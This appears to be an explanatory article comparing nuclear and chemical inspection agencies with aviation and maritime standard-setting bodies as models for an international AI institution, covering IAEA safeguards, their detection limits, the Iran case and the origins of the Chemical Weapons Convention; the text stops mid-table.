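# Inspection agency or standard-setting body: two models for an international AI institution

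## What is an inspection agency, and what is a standard-setting body?

No worldwide organisation regulates artificial intelligence (AI). People who propose one usually start from an existing organisation for another technology, often an inspection agency or a standard-setting body. An inspection agency is an international body whose own staff check facilities to see whether a state is keeping its commitments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for chemicals. A standard-setting body is an international body that adopts common technical rules, which governments apply and enforce at home. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets such rules for civil aviation and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) for shipping.

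All four are organisations of governments, in which companies have no vote. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls the IAEA the model cited most often for AI's security risks, and notes that ICAO and the IMO often serve as models for making national AI rules consistent. The choice matters because the two models require different things of the governments that join. A government that accepts inspection lets foreign officials into its plants, whereas one that accepts common standards passes and enforces rules it did not write alone, but its own officials still do the inspecting.

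### Whom the body checks, what it checks, and what follows a failure

The operator of a nuclear power station keeps records of the spent fuel in its storage pond, and the government reports the totals to the IAEA. Inspectors then visit the site and use instruments to confirm that the fuel is there. This is an example of verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party complies with an agreement. The IAEA's system of accounts, cameras, seals and inspections for nuclear material is called safeguards. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

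An ICAO auditor, by contrast, visits a government and checks whether it has written the international standards into its law and whether its aviation authority carries them out. ICAO does not audit airlines or manufacturers, as the Carnegie Endowment points out. Its auditors therefore detect an airline's careless mechanics only indirectly, when they find that the national regulator fails to catch them. This is a state audit, in which an international body examines how well a government applies and enforces the common rules.

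The inspector checks materials and activities, while the auditor checks laws and procedures. Measurement error aside, an inspector can establish whether fuel is missing from a pond, whereas a law that an auditor finds perfect on paper may be ignored in practice. But an audit of one ministry bears on every operator under its authority, and no corps of inspectors could visit them all.

The models also differ, though less clearly, in what happens when a state fails to comply. Under the IAEA's Statute, the treaty that created the agency, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy the violation and must report the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not act within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear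 assistance and demand the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds majority. The agency cannot itself stop a weapons programme, but it can turn a suspicion into a formal finding and report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

In aviation, the more immediate threat is commercial. Other states are expected to close their airspace to an airline that violates the rules, and an airline that cannot land abroad loses much of its business. This is an access condition, a rule that shuts anyone who does not comply out of a market, port, airspace or supply they need. ICAO's members can also impose formal penalties, including suspending a state's vote.

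### Four steps of intrusiveness

"Inspection" and "standards" are labels for whole organisations, but organisations do several jobs at once, so it is more exact to ask which jobs a body performs. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates four jobs that bear on rules: setting safety norms and standards, supporting their implementation, monitoring compliance, and controlling the inputs of a technology. Its "monitoring" category covers audits, evaluations, certificates and licences. That is too broad for this comparison, because a visit to a ministry and a visit to a laboratory intrude on a government's sovereignty to very different degrees. Dividing this category gives a ladder of four steps.

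1. **Writing rules.** The body adopts a common text. A government gives up some freedom to regulate as it likes, and sometimes not even that, because many international standards are optional.
2. **Helping states apply them.** Experts train regulators, draft model laws and advise on equipment. Outsiders now see something of how a country runs its affairs, but at that country's invitation.
3. **Auditing states.** The body examines laws, budgets, staff and procedures, and records what is missing. Governments can find this embarrassing, especially if the results become public.
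4. **Inspecting facilities.** International staff enter the sites where the activity takes place, take measurements, and compare what they find with what the government declared. Military and commercial secrets are now within reach of foreigners.

Control of inputs is not on the ladder, because governments can exercise it without an international body. Ho and colleagues cite the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which use their own export laws to restrict sales of certain AI chips and chip-making machines to China. An international body can also hold this power. The IAEA's founders authorised the agency to store nuclear material that members make available to it and to pass that material on to others under conditions.

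The table places the four organisations on these steps. The IAEA's *List of Member States* showed 180 members in November 2024, and two more had joined by September 2026. The figures for ICAO and the IMO are the Carnegie Endowment's from March 2024.

| | IAEA | OPCW | ICAO | IMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding treaty | IAEA Statute (1956) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Convention on International Civil Aviation (1944) | Convention on the IMO (1948) |
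| In force | 1957 | 1997 | 1947 | 1958 |
| Members | 182 (September 2026) | 193 (2024) | 193 (March 2024) | 175 (March 2024) |
| How it adopts rules | Board votes, by simple majority on most questions; safeguards rest on agreements with states | Main duties stand in the treaty; members seek consensus and can otherwise decide by two-thirds | Council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote; a state that departs from one must give notice | Members adopt treaties and amendments; many amendments bind unless enough states object |
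| Whom it checks | Nuclear facilities and the material in them | Chemical plants and military chemical sites | Governments | Governments |
| Sanction | Report to the Security Council; loss of assistance; suspension of membership rights | Suspension of rights; collective measures by members; referral to the UN | Suspension of vote; closure of airspace to offending airlines | None of its own; port authorities can detain ships |
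| Highest step | Inspecting facilities | Inspecting facilities | Auditing states | Auditing states |

An inspection agency can inspect states that are not its members. The IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024, when it had 180 members, because the duty to accept nuclear inspection comes mainly from a separate treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). NPT parties without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA whether or not they have joined the agency.

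### A difference of degree

The IAEA is itself a standard-setting body when it deals with the safety of reactors rather than the diversion of material into bombs, so the division in the last row of the table is less clean than it looks. Committees of national experts work on its standards for nuclear safety, radiation, waste, transport and emergencies, and the Board approves the two upper tiers, the Safety Fundamentals and the Safety Requirements. Member states are free to adopt these standards or not. The standards bind the IAEA in its own operations, but bind a state only in operations that the IAEA assists. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, takes the same view in *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, and adds that countries differ in how they use the standards, of which there have been more than 200.

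The IAEA is the world's best-known inspection agency, but it has less authority over its members on safety than ICAO does. An IAEA inspector may enter a power station to account for plutonium, but has no authority to order repairs to a failing cooling pump unless the plant is an agency project.

The standard-setting bodies audit governments as well as write standards. ICAO audits its members on safety and security, and it publishes the safety results but shares the security results only among governments. The IMO's audits of governments were voluntary until 2016, when it made them mandatory. The Carnegie Endowment judges the IMO's supervision weaker than ICAO's because the IMO has no mechanism for settling disputes and almost no provisions for enforcement. However, the IMO's rules are also enforced through inspections of ships, the equivalent of facilities. National port inspectors, who work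 for governments and not for the IMO, board foreign ships and can hold them in harbour.

For this reason, writers on AI have had trouble keeping inspection agencies and standard-setting bodies apart. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, including "coordination of policy and regulation" and "enforcement of standards or restrictions". The IAEA appears as a common example of both. The IMO appears under coordination, and again under enforcement for its role in ship registration. Ho and colleagues cite both ICAO and the IAEA as precedents for a single proposed organisation.

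The fourth step is a large one, because no number of audits gives inspectors a right of entry, but a government that takes it does not hand over control of its territory. For the projects and arrangements it covers, the IAEA's Statute entitles inspectors to "access at all times to all places and data", and to any person whose work involves the safeguarded items. The host government may send its officials along if they cause no delay. ICAO's auditors have no comparable right over airlines. But the nuclear right of entry also rests on agreement. Under the Statute, the agency applies safeguards to its own projects, to arrangements whose parties request them, and to a state's other activities when that state asks. Inspectors can also use the right only as far as conditions on the ground allow. In February 2026 the agency stopped all verification in the field in Iran because of the military conflict.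 By June, the IAEA (2026) reported to its Board, inspectors had made one routine visit, to the Bushehr power plant, and had inspected no other declared nuclear facility in the reporting period.

The legal rules often provide for adopting technical standards by vote, although diplomats and regulators like to describe the standards as an expression of international consensus, and negotiators usually do try to get everyone to agree. ICAO's Council adopts standards by a two-thirds majority, and the IAEA's Board settles most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting. An outvoted government relies less on a veto than on the ability to opt out. In aviation, it can give notice that its practice differs, and in nuclear safety, it can decline to use the standard.

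### How "an IAEA for AI" entered the debate

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the process in which computers adjust those numbers until the outputs fit a large body of example data. Compute is the computing power used to train or run models, and engineers measure it in operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or in chips. For language models, a common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time, so a model loses that status as more capable ones appear.

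Scholars had already proposed AI watchdogs modelled on the IAEA, but the idea reached a wide public through OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 22 May 2023, three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They expected the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence efforts. Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would answer to an international authority. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make this feasible, and suggested starting gradually, with companies voluntarily adopting parts of the scheme and individual countries following. Models well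 below the threshold would stay free of licences and audits, and each country would decide questions such as what an AI may say.

Three weeks later, on 12 June, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told reporters that he would be "favorable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) treated this as support for the AI executives' proposal, which is fair, though his phrasing was tentative. His support could make the idea more respectable, but he could not found an agency himself, and the Australian broadcaster SBS reported his caveat that the decision lay with member states.

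The slogan stuck, and it has caused some confusion, because the powers that OpenAI listed differ from the IAEA's. OpenAI's proposed authority would inspect systems and require audits, which has a nuclear parallel. It would also test whether systems meet safety standards and place restrictions on how widely developers deploy them and on levels of security. IAEA inspectors have the narrower task of establishing whether nuclear material has gone missing and whether a state has declared everything it should. The IAEA can require safety measures in projects that it assists or where a state has asked for them, but it has no general power over how a country runs its reactors or how many it builds. A body with all the powers on OpenAI's list would combine a standard-setter's rules, an inspector's right of entry, and something closer to the authority of a national licensing office.

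## How did nuclear inspection form, and what can it detect?

The first plan for controlling nuclear technology went further than the authority OpenAI described, because it would have taken the industry out of national hands. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which American officials and scientists published in March 1946, argued that inspectors could not police a world in which rival governments ran their own uranium and plutonium plants. Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, took a revised version to the United Nations that June. The central idea, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), was that nations would surrender the technology to an international organisation, which would control the raw materials and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work.

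Baruch added penalties that no great power could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet but was building one, wanted a ban and the destruction of all weapons first. Neither side would move before the other, and the plan had effectively failed by the end of the year. Hatz reports two explanations from historians. One lists Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. The other holds that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The second better fits the dispute over timing, because a state without a bomb had the most to lose from a freeze.

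### Technical help in exchange for controls

President Eisenhower asked for much less in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. By then the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, and secrecy had plainly not worked. Under Eisenhower's proposal, governments could keep their weapons and nuclear plants but would give part of their uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) to a new agency, which would use it for power, medicine and farming.

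When the IAEA opened in 1957, countries that received fuel, equipment or advice through the agency agreed in exchange to checks that these were not used "to further any military purpose", a phrase from the agency's Statute quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. A state that wanted no help could build what it liked without inspection.

The United States, Britain and Canada wanted the controls because they hoped to export nuclear technology without spreading nuclear weapons. India led the resistance, and its negotiator, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected that controls tied to aid would fall on poor countries, while any state able to build its own plants would escape them. His reading of the text was correct, and the Soviet Union supported India for several years. Supplier countries also preferred to sell directly to their customers and do their own checking,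 so Eisenhower's store of fissile material came to little and the new agency had few opportunities to use its right to inspect.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's first safeguards document, in 1961, covered only small reactors. Progress became easier after 1963, when the Soviet Union dropped its opposition because it had begun to worry more about new nuclear powers, especially West Germany, than about foreign inspectors. The agency's Board extended the rules to large reactors in 1964, rewrote them in 1965, and extended them to plants that process nuclear fuel in 1966 and 1968. Even then, the rules applied only to the items listed in an agreement.

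### The Non-Proliferation Treaty makes inspection general

Under the 1968 NPT, the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate on disarmament. All other parties promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA safeguards, in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from keeping the number of nuclear states small. The superpowers were also asking for inspections of other countries' plants, which are easier to agree on than inspections of their own.

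Resistance now came from the countries that would be inspected. West Germany, Japan and Italy had growing nuclear industries, and they feared that inspectors would pass trade secrets to competitors in the nuclear-weapon states, who faced no inspections. The United States and Britain responded by offering some of their own civil plants for inspection. Under agreements of this kind, the government lists the eligible facilities, leaving out military plants, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect.

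A committee of the Board wrote the model agreement, INFCIRC/153, in 1970 and 1971. Agreements based on it are called comprehensive safeguards agreements. They cover all nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" of a state, whoever supplied it. In return, the industrial countries got limits on routine inspections. Inspectors would go to agreed points in declared plants, for a limited number of days, and would work mainly from the plant's accounts. General inspection thus came about fourteen years after the agency opened, and the states subject to it helped write its terms.

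### What counts as a missing bomb

The purpose of a comprehensive agreement is "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and the IAEA quantifies both terms. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% of which is the fissile isotope uranium-235), an amount containing 25 kilograms of that isotope.

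Whether detection is timely depends on how much work remains to turn the material into a bomb. The IAEA estimates the material's conversion time, which is how long a well-prepared state would need to make it into metal weapon parts. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the matching detection goals, which the agency may relax for states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

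| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

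For the most dangerous materials, the target time for detecting a loss is longer than the conversion time, which is how long it takes to turn the material into metal weapon parts. A state that had prepared everything else could therefore have the parts ready before inspectors were due to notice the loss, although it would still have to assemble the weapon.

### Material accountancy

Inspectors look for a loss much as an auditor looks for missing money. They divide a plant into areas, and for each area the operator records what comes in and what goes out. From time to time the operator stops, measures everything on hand, and closes the balance:

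material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and finds 570 at the end. It should have 600 kilograms left, so 30 are unaccounted for. That is nearly four significant quantities, but it may not mean that any plutonium is missing.

The problem hardly arises at a power station. Fuel comes in numbered assemblies that an inspector can count, and about two spent assemblies from a common type of reactor contain a significant quantity, so a thief would have to remove large and very radioactive objects. Schemes to track AI chips rely on a similar count, with chips in place of fissile material. The problem arises at plants that handle material in bulk, such as a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. A liquid can't be counted, so the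 operator has to measure volumes and concentrations, and each measurement is slightly wrong.

A measurement error of 1% on 8,000 kilograms a year gives the yearly balance a standard deviation, or typical error, of 80 kilograms. Even when nothing is missing, the books will show a shortfall of about 80 kilograms in some years and a surplus of about 80 in others. Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a shortfall should trigger an alarm. If they accept false alarms in 5% of the years when nothing is missing, and the errors follow a bell curve, they must set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kilograms.

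A real loss of exactly 132 kilograms would cross that threshold only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to understate the loss as to overstate it. A loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger to be detected with 95% probability, which brings the total to about 3.3 × 80 = 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities.

| Plutonium really missing | Chance that the yearly balance raises an alarm |
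|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 264 kg | 95% |

With one bomb's worth missing, then, the alarm is barely more likely than with nothing missing.

These are round numbers, but real plants come close to them. Lyman reports that the IAEA itself used the factor of 3.29 to calculate how much missing material accounting could be expected to detect. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied it to the large Japanese reprocessing plant then planned at Rokkasho and got 246 kilograms. The agency dropped this measure from its criteria the following year, and Lyman suspects it did so partly to hide an embarrassing figure. He worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that opposes commercial reprocessing, so readers may discount his suspicion, but the calculation doesn't depend on it.

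More frequent balances make sudden losses easier to detect. If the same plant drew up a balance every month with the same 1% error, it would handle 667 kilograms between counts, and inspectors could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 22 kilograms. But someone who stole 2 kilograms a month would have three significant quantities within a year, and the theft would hardly stand out in any single month's figures. An instrument that always reads slightly high or low makes such gradual theft even harder to detect, because its errors add up from month to month instead of cancelling.

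Large shortfalls have turned up, and some took years to explain. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, where plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, the missing amount reached about 69 kilograms by 1994. According to Lyman, the operator spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and announced in late 1996 that the figure was below 10 kilograms. At Sellafield in Britain, the audit published in February 2005 showed 29.6 kilograms missing. In the same year, operators at Thorp, a reprocessing plant on that site, found that a broken pipe had leaked liquid containing some 190 kilograms of plutonium into a sealed part of the building. The accountants were the first to notice a problem, but only eight months after the leak began. Nobody has shown that a government took plutonium for a weapon in any of these cases, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out.

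### Seals, cameras and swabs

Inspectors therefore watch the material as well as measure it. They seal a container after checking its contents, so on the next visit they need only see whether anyone has opened it. Cameras cover storage ponds and doorways between visits. Seals and cameras maintain what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, meaning that an earlier measurement still holds as long as the seals are intact and the recordings show no removal. These devices work equally well for 8 kilograms and for 800, because nobody has to subtract one large uncertain number from another. But if a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors have to measure the material again.

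A determined government has ways to evade each safeguard. According to the IAEA, these include tampering with cameras, falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection. To counter them, inspectors measure radiation, make unannounced visits and compare the records of different plants.

All these methods start from plants and materials that a government has declared. The lecture slides *Nonproliferation, Safeguards, and Export Controls* list several routes to a bomb, including diverting material from a declared plant, building secret plants, and withdrawing from the treaty after building openly. According to the slides, traditional safeguards were designed to detect only diversion from declared plants.

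Iraq had joined the NPT and received regular inspections at its Tuwaitha research centre, but it secretly worked on uranium enrichment (raising the share of uranium-235) in buildings and at sites that inspectors did not visit. The IAEA learned the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council ordered Iraq to submit to far more intrusive searches. Iraq's accounts of its nuclear material had been largely correct, and inspectors had not misread them, but they left out the secret programme.

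In 1993 the agency started a reform called Programme 93+2 to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. Existing agreements allowed some of the new measures, including environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton swabs, and laboratories check the swabs for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. Enrichment and reprocessing plants shed these particles, which are hard to clean away. Analysing the uranium particles shows how far the uranium was enriched. Swabs cannot measure how much material a state holds, but they can show that nuclear work took place where the government had declared none.

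Other powers required new consent, so in 1997, forty years after the IAEA was founded, its Board approved a model Additional Protocol for states to sign. A state that signs reports on more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to centrifuge manufacture, and gives inspectors access to more places at short notice, often 24 hours. The shock of Iraq overcame much of the old resistance, but the protocol is voluntary, and some countries with significant nuclear programmes, including Brazil, have declined to sign. Even with the protocol, the IAEA promises only "credible assurances" and says that absolute assurance is impossible.

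### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

Governments decide what happens at each stage after the inspectors report, although the Statute makes the route from the inspectors through the Director General and the Board to the Security Council look automatic. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that 13 Board seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology and 22 to countries elected by the General Conference. Members first vote on whether the facts amount to non-compliance, and can then delay taking the matter further. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article from an Indian broadcaster, points out that the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but, despite its duty to report a violation, put off reporting it three times before the vote of September 2026.

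A binding Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. Wasil (2024) argues in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that enforcement depends on what the great powers want at the time.

### Three tests: Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Critics who say the agency has failed usually name these three countries, and they are right about Iraq before 1991. Iraq had signed the NPT but ran a large weapons programme, which the inspectors missed. The rules had steered inspectors away from undeclared sites, and the governments that wrote those rules knew about this gap.

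Iraq also provides the best evidence that inspection can reach the right conclusion. Inspectors returned in late 2002 with the wider powers the Security Council had granted, and in March 2003 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Despite this finding, the United States and its allies invaded within two weeks. American investigators later searched the country and confirmed that there had been no active programme.

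In North Korea the new methods worked almost at once. The country let inspectors in under a comprehensive agreement in 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested that it had carried out several operations and so had separated more plutonium than it declared. The agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites in early 1993. North Korea refused, and the Board reported the country to the Security Council within weeks.

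The Council urged North Korea to cooperate and imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium plants in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb in 2006. Detection arguably worked, since inspectors caught the false declaration within about a year and governments had more than a decade to act on it. But inspection could not keep a government in the treaty once it had decided to leave.

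Iran's case has lasted longer and is harder to judge. In 2002 an exiled opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed secret nuclear facilities there. Inspectors then established that Iran had broken its obligations, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and this time the enforcement process worked as intended. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain activities and imposed sanctions when it refused. The pressure led to negotiations, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspection in return for sanctions relief. IAEA reports confirmed that Iran was complying when the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Iran began to breach the limits after American sanctions returned.

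The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% by June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The significant quantity is 25 kilograms, so Iran had enough for a little over ten bombs if it enriched the uranium further. Inspectors knew this because they had been measuring the stock. They had also found uranium traces at undeclared sites that Iran could not explain, and the Board declared Iran in non-compliance for that reason on 12 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in soon afterwards.

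In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the attacks, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage observes that almost nobody disputed the agency's main findings about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". He concludes that trusted facts are not enough to settle a crisis. He adds that inspectors can track large-scale enrichment much more easily than they can establish whether a government has decided to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel disagreed on that question. But he also thinks it plausible that the crisis would not have come if the 2015 agreement had survived. This matters for the charge against the agency, because the inspectors did not cause the agreement to fail.

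Since then the agency has lost most of what it knew. The IAEA told its Board in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities that autumn. But Iran kept them out of the bombed ones, and the new war that began in February 2026 stopped their work again. A 14-point memorandum between the United States and Iran in June raised hopes that inspectors would return. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, read the deal as requiring access, while Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final settlement.

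On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China voted against. Both can veto any measure in the Council, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action as unlikely. The same step led to sanctions within the year in 2006, when the Board's procedure was the same but relations among the great powers were different.

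Iran let inspectors into the undamaged Bushehr power plant in September and nowhere else that quarter, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. At the Board's November meeting, the four Western governments that had sponsored the September resolution complained that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge of the enriched uranium for a year and a half. The goal for that kind of material is one month. Inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan. Libnanews reported in *Iran* (2026) that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and that a visit was due the next day, when the bombing began.

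The agency told its members on 13 November that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News's *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency was saying that it did not know whether material had been diverted, not accusing Iran of diverting it. The uranium may lie under rubble where the inspectors last saw it, or Iran may have moved it.

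Judging by this record, safeguards can miss a hidden programme and cannot stop an open one. There is much less support for the claim that they have failed altogether, because no government is known to have built a bomb from material it took out of a declared plant while comprehensive safeguards were in force there. It is impossible to say how much of that is due to fear of detection. The IAEA itself calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", and most states may never have wanted a bomb.

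Iran has meanwhile used the attacks to argue against inspection. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand access to threatened sites while it refused to condemn the strikes on them, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The Western governments reply that no technical obstacle prevents a visit and that safeguards are a legal duty. Iran's complaint is self-serving, since it was already in breach of that duty before the attacks. Other governments may still conclude that declaring a plant to inspectors did not protect it.

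## Why did governments and chemical companies accept inspection?

Nuclear inspectors mostly visit plants that governments own or license. The OPCW's inspectors cover a much larger private industry, which makes paint, medicines and plastics. The United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants in the early 1990s, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Many of these plants handled dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint ink, and a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step.

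Governments agreed to let foreign inspectors into private plants when they signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and the main American chemical trade association lobbied for the treaty.

### Weapons that the great powers could spare

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but governments could still make and store them. The United States and the Soviet Union each built up tens of thousands of tonnes. Diplomats in Geneva began discussing a complete ban in 1961 and had a formal mandate to negotiate one from 1983, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992).

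Inspection was the hardest issue. *Genesis and Historical Development*, published by NACWC, the Indian office that carries out the treaty, recounts that the United States proposed mandatory "challenge inspections" in 1984, which would let any member demand a search of a suspect site in another member's territory. The Soviet Union had long regarded such visits as spying, but it accepted the principle in 1987 under Mikhail Gorbachev. *Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bowman 2003) dates two later agreements between the superpowers to September 1989 and June 1990. In the first, they agreed to exchange data on their stockpiles and visit each other's sites. In the second, they agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. The second agreement never took effect, but it publicly committed both governments to destroying most of their stocks.

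Neither governments nor chemical companies were giving up much. Masks and protective suits save most trained soldiers from gas, the wind can blow it back over the army that released it, and both sides in the Cold War had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Iraq's use of gas against Iran in the 1980s showed that it killed most effectively where people had no protection, so the great powers had more to fear from its spread than to gain from keeping it. Iraq threatened American troops with gas in the Gulf War of 1991. That May, President George H. W. Bush dropped his demand to keep a small stock until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty, and gave up the right to retaliate with them. Negotiators finished the treaty on 3 September 1992, and 130 states signed it the following January, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to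 Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994).

The superpowers had reasoned in much the same way about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention they accepted the same terms as everyone else. Every member gives up its chemical weapons and opens its industry to inspection, so West Germany and Japan could not repeat their complaint that competitors in the nuclear-weapon states were exempt from inspection.

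### An industry that asked for wider inspection

The low military value of gas explains why governments gave it up, but not why companies agreed to open their plants. After the First World War, American firms that had made chemical weapons lobbied successfully against ratifying the Geneva Protocol, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. Companies changed their position after public anger over the use of napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam showed them how badly military work could damage their reputations.

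The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American chemical production capacity, began supporting a ban on chemical weapons in 1978. Its members no longer made these weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They also expected a treaty anyway and preferred to help write it, and they knew that opposing the ban would look bad.

In September 1989 the Australian government brought together diplomats and representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity in Canberra. Trade associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia pledged to work for a ban on chemical weapons. Libya and Syria stayed away, but the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* noted that both depended largely on foreign suppliers for precursors, the chemicals used to make the weapons.

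An industry group then met the negotiators regularly in Geneva. In June 1991 it asked for more inspections, and on this question the companies were more willing to accept inspection than their governments were. The draft mainly covered plants that made dual-use chemicals, most of them in Western countries. The industry associations proposed random inspections of any plant in the world that could make a weapon or a precursor, which would spread the burden more evenly and make it harder to hide production in an ordinary factory. The American government liked the idea at first, then helped to narrow it because the wider rule would have exposed secret military sites. Some developing countries also wanted it narrower.

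The negotiating countries also tested the procedures in more than 200 trial inspections at their own plants. The first American trial took place in February 1989 at a West Virginia factory that made a possible ingredient of nerve gas. The company put its costs at 100 hours of staff time and $10,000. The Pentagon estimated that a large site with secret defence work might spend $200,000 to $500,000, which the Office of Technology Assessment thought was probably too high. Even the Pentagon's figures are small for a large chemical company. The companies' main worry was that inspectors from rival countries would steal trade secrets.

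By the time the Senate considered the treaty, American companies also stood to lose exports, because members must restrict chemical sales to countries outside it. *Business backs the CWC*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the association's president warning of "hundreds of millions" of dollars in lost sales if the United States stayed out. That was roughly 1% of the industry's $60 billion in annual exports, a modest loss, but complying would also cost little. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it came into force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

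### Schedules, declarations and visits

The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps as a weapon, whether or not it appears on a list. The lists, known as schedules, determine which plants must report their work and receive routine visits. Negotiators sorted chemicals by how directly they lead to a weapon and how much industry needs them. The table combines the Office of Technology Assessment's account of the rules with the OPCW's (2025) inspection counts for 2024. An inspector-day is one inspector working for one day.

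| Category | Examples | Declare above (a year) | Open to inspection above (a year) | Notice of a visit | Visits in 2024 | Inspector-days per visit |
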